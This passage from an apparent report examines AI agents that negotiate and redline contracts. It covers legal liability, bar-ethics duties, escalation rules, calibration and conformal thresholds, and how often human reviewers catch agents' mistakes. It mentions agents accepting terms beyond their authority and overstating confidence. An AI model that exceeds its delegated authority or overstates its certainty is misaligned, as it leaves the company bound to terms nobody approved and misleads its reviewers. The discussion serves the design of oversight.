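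That exception would probably not help a buyer whose agent accepted a 36-month cap. Published tests show that agents accept too readily, and a buyer whose own tests had shown the same could hardly call the acceptance unexpected. The supplier asked for 36 months, so it has little reason to suspect a mistake when the buyer agrees. The buyer would have a much better case if its agent had agreed to pay $2 million a year for a $200,000 service.

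Lawyers also disagree about how existing law reaches this result. The UK law firm Cripps reasons in *Artificial acceptance* that an AI system has no legal identity, so it can't be an agent in the legal sense and is instead a tool whose user is bound by the terms it accepts. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) draws an analogy with apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a company can be bound by someone who had no permission to act for it if the company's own conduct led the other side to believe they did. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains that a chatbot's internal rules set its actual authority, while its apparent authority depends on what the business led customers to believe.

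The difference matters if the supplier knows about the limits. A supplier that has read "only our general counsel can approve uncapped liability" can't easily claim that it reasonably believed the agent could approve it. If the agent is only an instrument, it is less clear how much that warning would matter.

The chatbot rulings so far suggest that courts will hold companies responsible, but they concern false statements. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) describes how a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports a similar decision by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, which held a medical practice responsible for its chatbot's statements and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. Neither the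 tribunal nor the court had to decide whether a machine had validly accepted a negotiated term.

In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades that software had made on a cryptocurrency platform at about 250 times the market rate. The platform's operator had reversed the trades, but a majority of the judges held the operator to them. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules. When a company uses a language model, nobody there or at its vendor chooses in advance how the model will answer a particular redline, so a court would need another way to decide what the company knew. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this question and left it to judges.

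Legal 500 also cites Amazon v. Perplexity, a dispute about an AI shopping agent, as a warning. In August 2026, a US appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction in the case, and it remains unsettled whether the user or the agent is "accessing" a system. Because that question concerns computer access, the case may end without a ruling on contract formation.

Parties can settle some of this themselves. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses for businesses that expect to deal with each other through automated systems. It is a working draft that the European Law Institute hasn't adopted. Under one version, a company isn't bound when its system departs from limits the company set in accordance with the contract. Another version also requires the company to give prompt notice, so a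 buyer that discovers the mistake a year later would remain bound.

Those clauses suit companies with a continuing relationship. With a new supplier, the buyer can take a simpler precaution and state at the start, and again in the agent's emails, that nothing binds it until a named officer signs. The buyer then has to follow that rule itself. If it lets the agent complete 40 contracts with the same supplier, it will struggle to argue on the 41st that the supplier should have known the agent couldn't bind it. The buyer also needs to be able to show what it authorised. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* argues that many apparent disputes about contract formation are really about who acted and with what authority.

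A company may recover little by suing the agent's vendor. Standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months' fees, according to a blog post by Goryachev that cites an insurance industry report. If the agent costs $50,000 a year and mistakenly accepts $600,000 of liability, the company could bear most of the loss.

### What lawyers' professional duties add

An in-house lawyer who uses an agent has professional duties that remain even if the company approves a generous authority table. In the US, the usual starting point is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 from July 2024. LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) reports that, under the opinion, lawyers needn't become experts in AI but must reasonably understand the capabilities and limitations of the specific tool they use. A lawyer who lets an agent send redlines therefore needs more than general familiarity with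 chatbots. Business Law Today's *Legal Ethics and Practical Considerations for Business Lawyers Using AI* quotes the opinion's list of duties, which includes supervising "employees and agents". JD Supra's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that the opinion is persuasive but not binding. State bars can take a different position.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells lawyers not to let an agent make "substantive legal determinations" or act in a representative capacity without a lawyer's meaningful supervision and review. It says that more autonomous systems need more oversight, which the lawyer should reassess when the model changes or the system takes on a new legal task. It also forbids letting an agent send client information externally on its own without appropriate safeguards and human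 review.

Read literally, that last rule is a serious obstacle to an agent that sends redlines before a lawyer has read them, since a redline reveals the client's negotiating position. The guidance also makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs and decisions. A lawyer could argue that she made the legal determination when she wrote "accept up to 24 months", and that the agent only applied it. This argument seems reasonable for a cap with a clear number and no exceptions, but it is much weaker for a clause that requires interpretation. The guidance doesn't specify when applying a lawyer's instruction becomes a legal determination, or whether checking a sample of decisions afterwards counts as meaningful review. Until a bar authority clarifies these points, a California lawyer who wants to be safe should read redlines before they go out.

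States also differ on what the lawyer is supervising. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) covers marketing and client intake, but its reasoning could extend to contract work. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the opinion applies the rule on non-lawyer assistants to the company that provides the service, not to the AI agent itself. California treats supervision of the technology as part of the lawyer's own competence. A careful team would look closely at both the vendor, as Oregon's approach suggests, and the agent's decisions, as California's does. Alabama's opinion also covers agentic tools, and National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) reports that it creates no new duties.

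These rules apply to lawyers, so if a procurement department buys its own agent and lets it approve supplier contracts, the bar has no direct authority over the procurement manager. It is unclear how much responsibility falls on the lawyer who wrote the playbook, so she has good reason to find out who is using it.

### Do fixed rules send too much to lawyers?

An authority table could stop too many contracts. If it has six independent triggers that each apply to 10% of contracts, about 47% of contracts will stop at least once. The real share would probably be lower, because triggers tend to occur together in difficult contracts, but a table with 30 triggers could still leave the agent with almost nothing to decide. Lawyers who receive dozens of trivial notes a day may start approving them without reading them, and business teams may look for ways around the process.

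Some of those escalations will show that the table is wrong. For example, the buyer's general counsel might approve a 36-month cap every time it appears in a contract worth less than $100,000 a year. The company risks at most $300,000 on each of these contracts, less than the $400,000 it already accepts on larger ones, so the limit should be in dollars. The general counsel can make that change in one line, and the agent can then decide those cases. Letting a confident agent ignore the limit would also reduce the number of notes, but the company would be taking on extra risk that nobody had agreed to.

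Another option is to keep a person involved without asking them to approve every step. The attorneys in RedlineBench made about 30 changes per turn. If an agent makes that many in each of two turns, a lawyer who approves every change would make 60 decisions on one contract, or 30,000 a year for 500 contracts. Legal 500 argues that as agents chain more steps together, it becomes less practical for a person to approve each one, and that a staged workflow with defined checkpoints and a limited scope at each stage lasts better.

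In the running example, checkpoints could come before each of the two redlines goes to the supplier and before signature, so the lawyer would look at the contract three times instead of 60. She would see the issues list next to each redline, and before signature she would compare the final text with the approvals on file. Each review takes longer than approving a single edit, but she sees how the concessions fit together, which she can't do when they arrive one at a time. The checkpoints have to come before the agent sends or signs anything.

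Foley's account gives no data showing that staged workflows produce better contracts, and the firm has rolled out Harvey's agents. The argument from volume is still strong, because nobody can seriously consider 30,000 separate edits a year. Even with checkpoints, the agent still needs the authority table to determine whom to ask, because a lawyer reading a whole redline may approve a 36-month cap that only the general counsel can accept. The table can also be used to decide which contracts need the full set of checkpoints. Where professional rules allow it, a standard confidentiality agreement that triggers nothing in the table could go out without a checkpoint. A contract with an uncapped liability clause should stop for review, however simple the rest of it looks.

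## Can an agent tell when it is likely to be wrong?

An authority table sets out what an agent may decide, but the agent will still misread some clauses within its authority. If it could tell which ones, it could send those to a lawyer and decide the rest. Agents tend to be right more often when they report high confidence or give the same answer on every run. These signals are good enough to choose which clauses get a second look when a mistake would be cheap, but too weak to rely on when a mistake would cost $20,000.

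### Calibration and coverage

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 decisions it makes at 90% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch as expected calibration error. They group the decisions by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

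Suppose an agent reviews 100 liability clauses. It reports 95% confidence on 60 of them and gets 51 right, which is 85%. On the other 40 it reports 70% confidence and gets 30 right, which is 75%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the clauses gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points, or 0.08.

A low calibration error isn't enough for deciding which clauses to escalate to a lawyer. The agent's confidence also has to be lower on the clauses it gets wrong. An agent that gets 90% of clauses right and reports 90% confidence on every one has a calibration error of zero, but a lawyer can't use those scores to choose which clauses to check.

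If it is, the agent can lower its error rate by deciding fewer cases itself. The share it decides is its coverage. At full coverage, the agent in the example gets 19 of 100 clauses wrong. If it escalates the 40 clauses with 70% confidence, its coverage falls to 60%, and it gets 9 of the other 60 wrong, or 15%. That is a poor trade, because it had 30 of the 40 escalated clauses right. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage for every possible confidence threshold. A buyer should ask for the whole curve, since a vendor can quote a very low error rate by picking a point where the agent decides hardly anything.

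Even a perfect signal has a price. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that a system must escalate to reach a target error rate:

(current error rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

To cut its error rate from 19% to 5%, the agent would have to escalate at least 14.7% of clauses, and that would be enough only if it would have got every escalated clause wrong.

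### Stated confidence

The easiest signal to get is the number an agent gives when asked how sure it is. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this on case law, not contracts. Each item paired a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case with five candidate statements of what the earlier case decided. Demir replaced the correct statement in some items with a similar one from another case, and added the option "none of these". In a pilot with 1,000 items, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna still chose a statement in 60% of the items that had no correct one. Its confidence in those wrong choices averaged 0.91, and its calibration error was 0.29.

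When Demir treated every answer below 0.90 as an abstention, wrong choices fell to about the same level as with a second model's veto. But a team needs items with known answers to find a threshold like that. A team that had guessed 0.80 would probably have let most of the wrong choices through.

Agents also overrate their work on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had agents attempt 100 software repairs, then asked an agent built on the same model how likely each repair was to work. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% when 35% of the repairs worked, and Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77% when 22% did. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates, but GPT-5.2-Codex's fell about equally for good and bad repairs, so it became less overconfident without getting better at telling them apart. Asking an agent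 what is wrong with a redline is still worth trying, since the bug-hunting review cost only $0.52 per task.

An agent's reported confidence does carry some information about whether it is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues the claim in its title, but it also reports that models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

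A confidence score can also refer to something other than the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tested 14 models that had been told to report zero confidence whenever they gave no answer. They did so in 6.9% to 79.6% of those cases, depending on the model. Most models tended to report 1 instead, and some gave figures such as 0.95, which plausibly expressed confidence in the decision not to answer. So if a contract agent reports "no cap found, confidence 97%", software that escalates only scores below 90% won't flag the contract, even though the general counsel needs to know about a missing cap.

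A threshold on stated confidence works only if answers given with the same confidence are right as often on new contracts as on the ones the team tested. An agent tested on software agreements might receive its first construction contract, in which one clause limits damages for delay to 10% of the price and nothing limits any other liability. If the agent mistakes that clause for a cap on all liability, it may well report the same 95% confidence as on a software agreement, because the clause is clearly worded.

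### Clauses that aren't there

Contract reviewers often ask for clauses that a contract doesn't contain. In *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, Tekin (2026) measured how often a system answers anyway, using CUAD, a public set of contracts in which experts marked 41 kinds of clause. In the 102 test contracts, 2,938 of 4,182 questions had no answer, and the system returned text for 1,335 of those 2,938 (45.4%). When asked for a minimum commitment, it returned text for all 70 contracts that had none.

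These are real contract questions, but the system was an older, much smaller kind of language model that copies out passages, so a current agent would probably do better. Tekin also set the thresholds to find as many genuine clauses as possible, which makes false answers more likely.

The results on rare clauses are more relevant to a legal team. Tekin used 62 labelled contracts to set a separate threshold for each kind of clause. None of the 62 contained a source code escrow clause, under which a supplier deposits its code with a third party. The system therefore had no threshold for escrow and returned nothing for it in any test contract, so it missed the one contract that had such a clause. A team that counted only false alarms would have given the system a perfect score on escrow, because it never raised one.

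Newer models also answer when they should abstain. Demir's main study used 5,314 case-law items, some of which had no correct statement to choose. On those, six language models chose a wrong statement 38–86% of the time. Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so 30% of the time. But Jev also abstained on 26% of the items that had a correct answer, while the six language models abstained on fewer than 8%.

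### Disagreement between repeated runs

A team can also run the same contract through the agent several times and escalate when the answers differ. This only catches mistakes that vary from run to run. If the agent consistently mistakes the delay limit in a construction contract for a general cap, the answers will match and the team won't escalate the error.

In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a given statement, for example about copying confidential information. They asked each model one such question about each of 93 contracts 12 times, varying the presentation slightly. When all 12 of a model's answers agreed, they were right 92.1% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5 and 79.8% for Jev, with the other two models in between.

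Disagreement among an agent's repeated answers was a useful warning. Sonnet gave the same answer all 12 times on 76 of the contracts. On the other 17, only about half its answers were right, so those are worth a lawyer's review. Reviewing them would still leave six contracts on which Sonnet was wrong all 12 times. GPT-6 Astra's mistakes were even more consistent. In an initial round with 30 questions, it changed its answer on two and gave the same wrong answer every time on six, so a team that relied on disagreement would have missed those six.

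Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) simulated a complete escalation system in *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*. The task, sorting documents before a lawsuit, is only loosely related to contract work. Lawyers look for privileged documents, such as advice to a client, which they may withhold from the other side. Handing one over by mistake can waive the protection. An agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classified each document ten times and escalated it to an attorney if the answers varied too much.

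| Documents escalated | Privileged documents wrongly cleared for the other side |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| 12.4% | 5.1% |
| 23.7% | 3.2% |
| 47.9% | 1.7% |
| All | 0.4% |

Sinha and colleagues' abstract reports a 61% reduction in risk, which they measured when the system escalated 23.7% of documents to attorneys. When it escalated 12.4%, the reduction was 39%. The first escalations helped most, and going from 23.7% to 47.9% doubled the attorneys' work but removed only another 1.5 points of risk. The 5,000 documents were synthetic. The system also had other safeguards that the study didn't test separately, so some of the improvement may not come from escalation.

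### A second model's check

Legal teams can also have a second model decide the same case and send it to a person when the two disagree. In Demir's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong answer on 18.4% of the case-law items. Accepting its answer only when Perplexity's decision model agreed cut that to 9.4%. However, the share of items sent to a person even though a correct answer was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is about one extra needless review for every wrong answer avoided, which most legal teams would probably accept.

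The method works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. On Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks, models from three developers agreed in 87% of cases on whether an agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

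It is unclear how much a buyer gains by choosing the second model from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they came from the same developer, and also if they were more accurate. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models acting as judges were about as correlated across providers as within one. A different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of model as graders and found that language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Demir's better result came from a different task, and even there the two models together missed half the wrong answers.

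A legal team can test how often a second model misses the first model's mistakes by giving it decisions that the first got wrong and counting how many it approves. The team should repeat the count for each new type of contract, because two models that rarely share a mistake on software agreements could both misread the delay limit in a construction contract, especially if their training data included few such contracts.

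### Thresholds set on labelled cases

Conformal methods use labelled cases to choose an escalation threshold with a statistical guarantee. They work with any score, including stated confidence or the share of runs that agree. In the version Kotte describes, the team would collect, say, 200 liability clauses for which a lawyer has recorded the right decision, and have the agent decide and score each one. The team starts with a very strict threshold, calculates the error rate among the cases that score above it, and adds a margin for the small sample. If the total is within the target error rate, the team lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the check. It stops as soon as the total exceeds the target, and uses the lowest threshold that passed.

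The simplest margin is √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n), where n is the number of cases above the threshold and δ is the risk of a wrong guarantee that the team is willing to accept. With 200 cases and a δ of 10%, the margin is 8.7 points, so even if the agent got all 200 right, the team could only claim an error rate below 8.7%. Tighter formulas exist, but none can guarantee a very low error rate from a small sample.

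Conformal prediction, a related method, gives a set of possible answers, which for a clause might be "accept", "reject" or both. The system acts alone only if the set contains a single answer. With a 95% target, the set includes the right answer in at least 95% of all cases. Because that figure covers all cases together, the decisions the system makes alone may be right less than 95% of the time.

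Saka (2026), *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, found a large difference between the share of all cases that a system decided wrongly and the error rate among the cases it decided itself. The system predicted from the facts of 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases whether the Court had found a violation, so this is evidence about selective automation in law and not about contracts. With an ordinary conformal method and a 95% target, wrong automatic decisions made up 3.8% of all cases, which was within the target. But the system decided only 29% of the cases itself, and 14.1% of those decisions were wrong.

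Saka then set separate thresholds for the two outcomes and limited errors among the automatic decisions. Accuracy on those decisions rose to 96.8%, but the share of cases decided automatically fell to 14%. The paper reports that "0.5% of errors" escaped review, but it defines that figure as a share of all cases. Review missed 3.7% of the errors the system would have made. Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company. The study's two language models scored only 200 cases, so the result on 1,000 cases came from word-frequency statistics. The Court found a violation in about 90% of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have been right about 90% of the time.

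The guarantees assume that new cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A new type of contract breaks this condition. When Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. These were hard transfers, with error rates above the target before any escalation, and the tasks were general ones such as extracting names and answering questions. Still, the results show that a threshold can stop keeping errors within the target even if the agent and the software haven't changed. A team whose threshold comes from software agreements should therefore escalate construction contracts until it has labelled enough of them.

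Even on familiar contracts, a guarantee that holds on average can fail on rare cases. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, point out that a method can meet a 90% target by covering 96% of common cases and under 1% of rare ones. In contract review, the rare cases might be the few drafts with an exception hidden below the cap. Across 15 datasets on subjects such as fraud and equipment failure, using a separate threshold for each class raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 points. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) reports a similar problem when several languages share one threshold. Separate thresholds met the target in each language, but some languages then needed far more human review.

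A team could set a threshold for each contract type, but every threshold needs enough labelled cases of its own. In Saka's study, too few labelled cases had the less common outcome, so the guarantee for that outcome failed in 46% of random splits of the data, when it should have failed in at most 5%.

### When is a review worth its cost?

The right threshold depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, L the loss if a wrong decision takes effect, R the cost of a review, and c the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of wrong decisions she notices and corrects. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If a lawyer reviews the decision, the company pays R and still bears the loss from mistakes she misses, which is p × (1 − c) × L. Review is cheaper when

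R + p × (1 − c) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × c × L > R

The agent should escalate when the chance of error (p), multiplied by the chance that review catches the error (c) and the loss the error would cause (L), exceeds the cost of review (R). This means it should escalate when p is greater than R ÷ (c × L).

In the software example, suppose that overlooking an exception to the cap gives the company a 5% chance of losing $400,000, for an expected loss of $20,000. A review costs $60 and catches 80% of mistakes. The threshold is then 60 ÷ (0.8 × 20,000), or 0.375%, so the agent should decide alone only if it is at least 99.625% likely to be right. An agent that states its confidence in whole percentages can't meet this standard without claiming to be certain, because 99% is too low.

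Saka gives a similar rule without the catch rate, which assumes that the reviewer never misses a mistake and so makes review look better than it is. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying agents in companies, evaluates human review as part of the system for this reason. If the reviewer caught only 40% of mistakes, the threshold would double to 0.75%, because the review would be worth less. A team in that position should improve the review before it lets the agent decide more. The rule also ignores reviewers who change a correct decision to a wrong one, which Singh and colleagues include in their version.

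Showing that an agent's error rate is below a low threshold takes a great deal of evidence. In the table, the review cost stays at $60 and the catch rate at 80%, while the loss varies. The last column shows how many decisions in a row the agent would have to get right before a team could be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below the threshold.

| Loss from a wrong decision | Escalate if the chance of error exceeds | Decisions needed without a single error |
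|---|---|---|
| $500 | 15% | 19 |
| $2,000 | 3.75% | 79 |
| $20,000 | 0.375% | 798 |
| $200,000 | 0.0375% | about 8,000 |

Results from small samples are less certain than they look. Tekin's system gave no false answers on the 19 test contracts that had no governing law clause, but the 95% interval for its true error rate reached 16.8%. Getting 27 of 30 cases right is 90% accuracy, but the 95% interval runs from 74.4% to 96.5%.

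For the $20,000 loss, all 798 decisions would have to come from the same version of the agent, concern the same kind of clause in the same kind of contract, and be ones the agent was confident enough to keep. If a company signs 500 such agreements a year and the agent keeps 300 of the decisions, collecting and labelling enough of them would take more than two and a half years. A single mistake would raise the requirement to about 1,260 decisions. The vendor will probably have replaced the underlying model long before then. A low average error rate also wouldn't prove that a particular decision is safe, because the average covers easy clauses as well as hard ones.

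With a fixed rule, the company doesn't need to estimate p. It can have a lawyer read the liability terms in every software agreement, however confident the agent is and even when the cap is within the agent's authority. For 500 agreements, that costs $30,000 a year. If the agent gets 1% of them wrong, its five mistakes would cost $100,000, and the lawyer prevents $80,000 of that. If it gets only 0.2% wrong, the lawyer prevents $16,000, and the company spends $14,000 more than it saves. The company can waste at most $30,000 a year on this review, whereas trusting an agent that turns out worse than expected could cost far more.

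The rule has to apply to every agreement of that type, not just those where the agent reports an exception, because the serious mistakes are the exceptions it misses. For terms where mistakes matter less, such as the length of a notice period, a threshold makes more sense because a team could realistically label 79 past decisions.

### Confident errors and needless escalations

An escalation system can fail by letting an agent's wrong decision stand (a confident error) or by sending a lawyer a decision the agent got right (a needless escalation). A team should count the two separately, because changing the escalation threshold usually reduces one and increases the other.

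When mistakes are rare, even a fairly good signal mostly flags correct decisions. Suppose the agent handles 500 contracts a year, makes ten decisions in each, and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 100 wrong decisions out of 5,000. If the signal flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, the lawyers will receive 570 flags a year, 80 for real mistakes and 490 for correct decisions.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how much each mistake would cost. The 570 reviews cost $34,200. If lawyers catch 80% of the 80 mistakes, they prevent 64. At $500 per mistake, that saves $32,000, slightly less than the reviews cost. At $20,000 per mistake, it saves $1.28 million, which easily justifies reviewing the 490 notes that contain no mistake. But lawyers who find nothing wrong in six out of seven notes may start to skim them and catch fewer than 80% of the mistakes.

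The agent also keeps 20 wrong decisions. A vendor could report this as 0.4% of all decisions, 0.45% of the 4,430 decisions the agent kept, or 20% of its mistakes, which is the share the signal misses. The 0.45% is the figure to compare with the cost threshold, and it is too high for a $20,000 loss.

Lawyers see every needless escalation, but they won't see a confident error unless someone checks the decisions the agent didn't escalate. That takes a large sample. A lawyer who checked 200 of those 4,430 decisions at random would have about a 40% chance of missing all 20 errors.

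## Do lawyers catch the agent's mistakes when they review its work?

Lawyers catch some of an agent's mistakes and miss others. Company policies often rely on "a human in the loop", but the reviewing lawyer protects the company only from the mistakes she notices. The escalation rule in the last section assumed that she catches 80% of them, but a team that has never measured its own catch rate can't tell whether it is closer to 90% or 30%. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of New York's court rules on AI, points out that existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail but not how likely a reviewer is to notice. The closest evidence comes from experiments with law students and doctors.

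### How automation bias arises in contract review

Automation bias is the tendency of reviewers to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The agent's note can encourage this in contract review. Suppose the note quotes the 24-month cap in clause 11.2 but overlooks the confidentiality exception in clause 11.4. The lawyer opens clause 11.2, confirms the cap and approves the contract. Williams calls the agent's mistake an error of omission, and a lawyer can find it only by reading the contract herself.

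Most of the agent's work is also sound, which makes checking feel unnecessary. If an agent misses a critical term in 3% of contracts, a lawyer will see about 32 sound reviews for every bad one. LSJ, an Australian legal journal, describes a University of Wollongong study of "verification drift", in which users start out cautious but gradually trust the AI's polished answers too much.

Lawyers also have little time for review. A team with 160 hours a month to review 1,000 contracts can spend less than ten minutes on each, which makes it hard to verify a 60-page contract with an exception buried in a schedule. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

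A lawyer might have missed clause 11.4 even without the agent, in which case automation bias didn't cause the mistake. To separate the effect of automation bias from ordinary oversights, researchers compare reviewers who see the AI's output with reviewers who don't.

### Experiments with law students

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt collection files from a Los Angeles court against seven legal requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant when the defendant doesn't respond. One group worked alone, while the other saw an AI system's verdict on each requirement, with an explanation and quotations from the file.

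The students with AI were right 5.3 percentage points more often and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. For a legal team, the more important figure is how many defective files they caught:

| What the student had to check | Reviews of defective files | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% |
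| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% |

Combining these figures gives a detection rate of about 75% of defects without AI and 84% with it. Worledge and colleagues warn that several of the differences reflect only one or two cases.

The students using the AI caught most of its mistakes, but for several requirements they showed automation bias, accepting some wrong verdicts on files that the unaided students had judged correctly. These cases were few, and the gains from correct advice outweighed them.

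This is encouraging for contract teams, with some reservations. The students had a fixed list of questions, so they knew what to look for even when the AI overlooked it. They had also just finished 80 minutes of training, and they reviewed 12 cases in an afternoon instead of hundreds over several months, which left little time for their caution to wear off.

Another experiment shows that the choice of tool affects what reviewers miss. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with different AI tools. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), there were 127 students, and those with a tool that draws on legal sources submitted about as many hallucinations as those with no AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model without such sources, produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations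 that their own checks failed to remove before they submitted the work.

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, examined AI systems' confident errors and law students' checking habits. They gave three systems 60 problems in Indian contract law and counted the wrong answers each gave with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. ChatGPT gave 4 such answers, Perplexity 9 and Meta AI 19. Those 19 were all of Meta AI's errors, so a reviewer couldn't have used its confidence to decide what to check. The researchers had told each system to rule like a Supreme Court judge, which may have raised its confidence.

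John and colleagues surveyed 380 law students in India but didn't show them wrong AI answers, so the study doesn't measure how often students catch AI mistakes. About 79% said they had come across a citation that an AI had made up, and 52.6% said they only "sometimes" cross-check AI output. Students who had seen several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none. Seeing fabrications may make people more careful, but people who check more will also find more of them. The survey can't separate these explanations.

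### Experiments with doctors

Some of the clearest measurements of catch rates come from medicine, where researchers have deliberately put errors into AI output. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, but 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

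*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Omissions may still be harder for lawyers to spot. A reply to a patient is short, and a doctor can often tell from the patient's question what it should contain. A lawyer who reads an agent's note on a 60-page contract has less to go on.

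*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less for the most experienced, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

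Other results are milder. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias in its purest form about 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect an effect. It did seem to make the resulting errors worse.

These experiments differ too much for a legal team to apply their catch rates to its own reviewers. They show that professional qualifications don't guarantee a high catch rate, and training may not either. NEJM Clinician reports on a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given error-free suggestions.

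### Do explanations help reviewers spot wrong answers?

Explanations make people more willing to accept advice, but the available experiments, mostly from outside law, provide little evidence that explanations help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If an agent is usually right, explanations like these would improve overall accuracy without helping lawyers catch its mistakes.

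The effect also depends on the reader's experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, was wrong, and gave a text explanation, people with no AI experience switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for experienced users. One likely reason is that people don't closely examine a long explanation if it sounds plausible. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several earlier studies for this pattern.

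Showing lawyers more of the model's reasoning may not help them catch its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors saw a model's answer first and its chain of thought afterwards. The chain of thought didn't reduce the harm from biased answers, though the estimates were very imprecise. So even if an agent's explanation faithfully shows faulty reasoning, a lawyer may still be persuaded by it.

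Quotations from the source are more promising. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which giving users evidence they could check reduced overreliance, while giving them accounts of the model's reasoning did not. For this reason, they designed their system around quotations. But they compared it with using no AI, so their results don't show how much the quotations contributed.

### Reading the contract before the agent's note

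*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that explain the AI system to its users and those that make users weigh the evidence for themselves. The second group makes more sense for omissions, because a lawyer who has read the liability section doesn't depend on the agent to tell her about clause 11.4.

A lawyer can form a view before seeing the agent's. For example, the lawyer reads the liability terms and writes down the cap and any exceptions before opening the agent's note. This isn't enough by itself, since the people who switched to wrong answers in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* had all made their own choice first.

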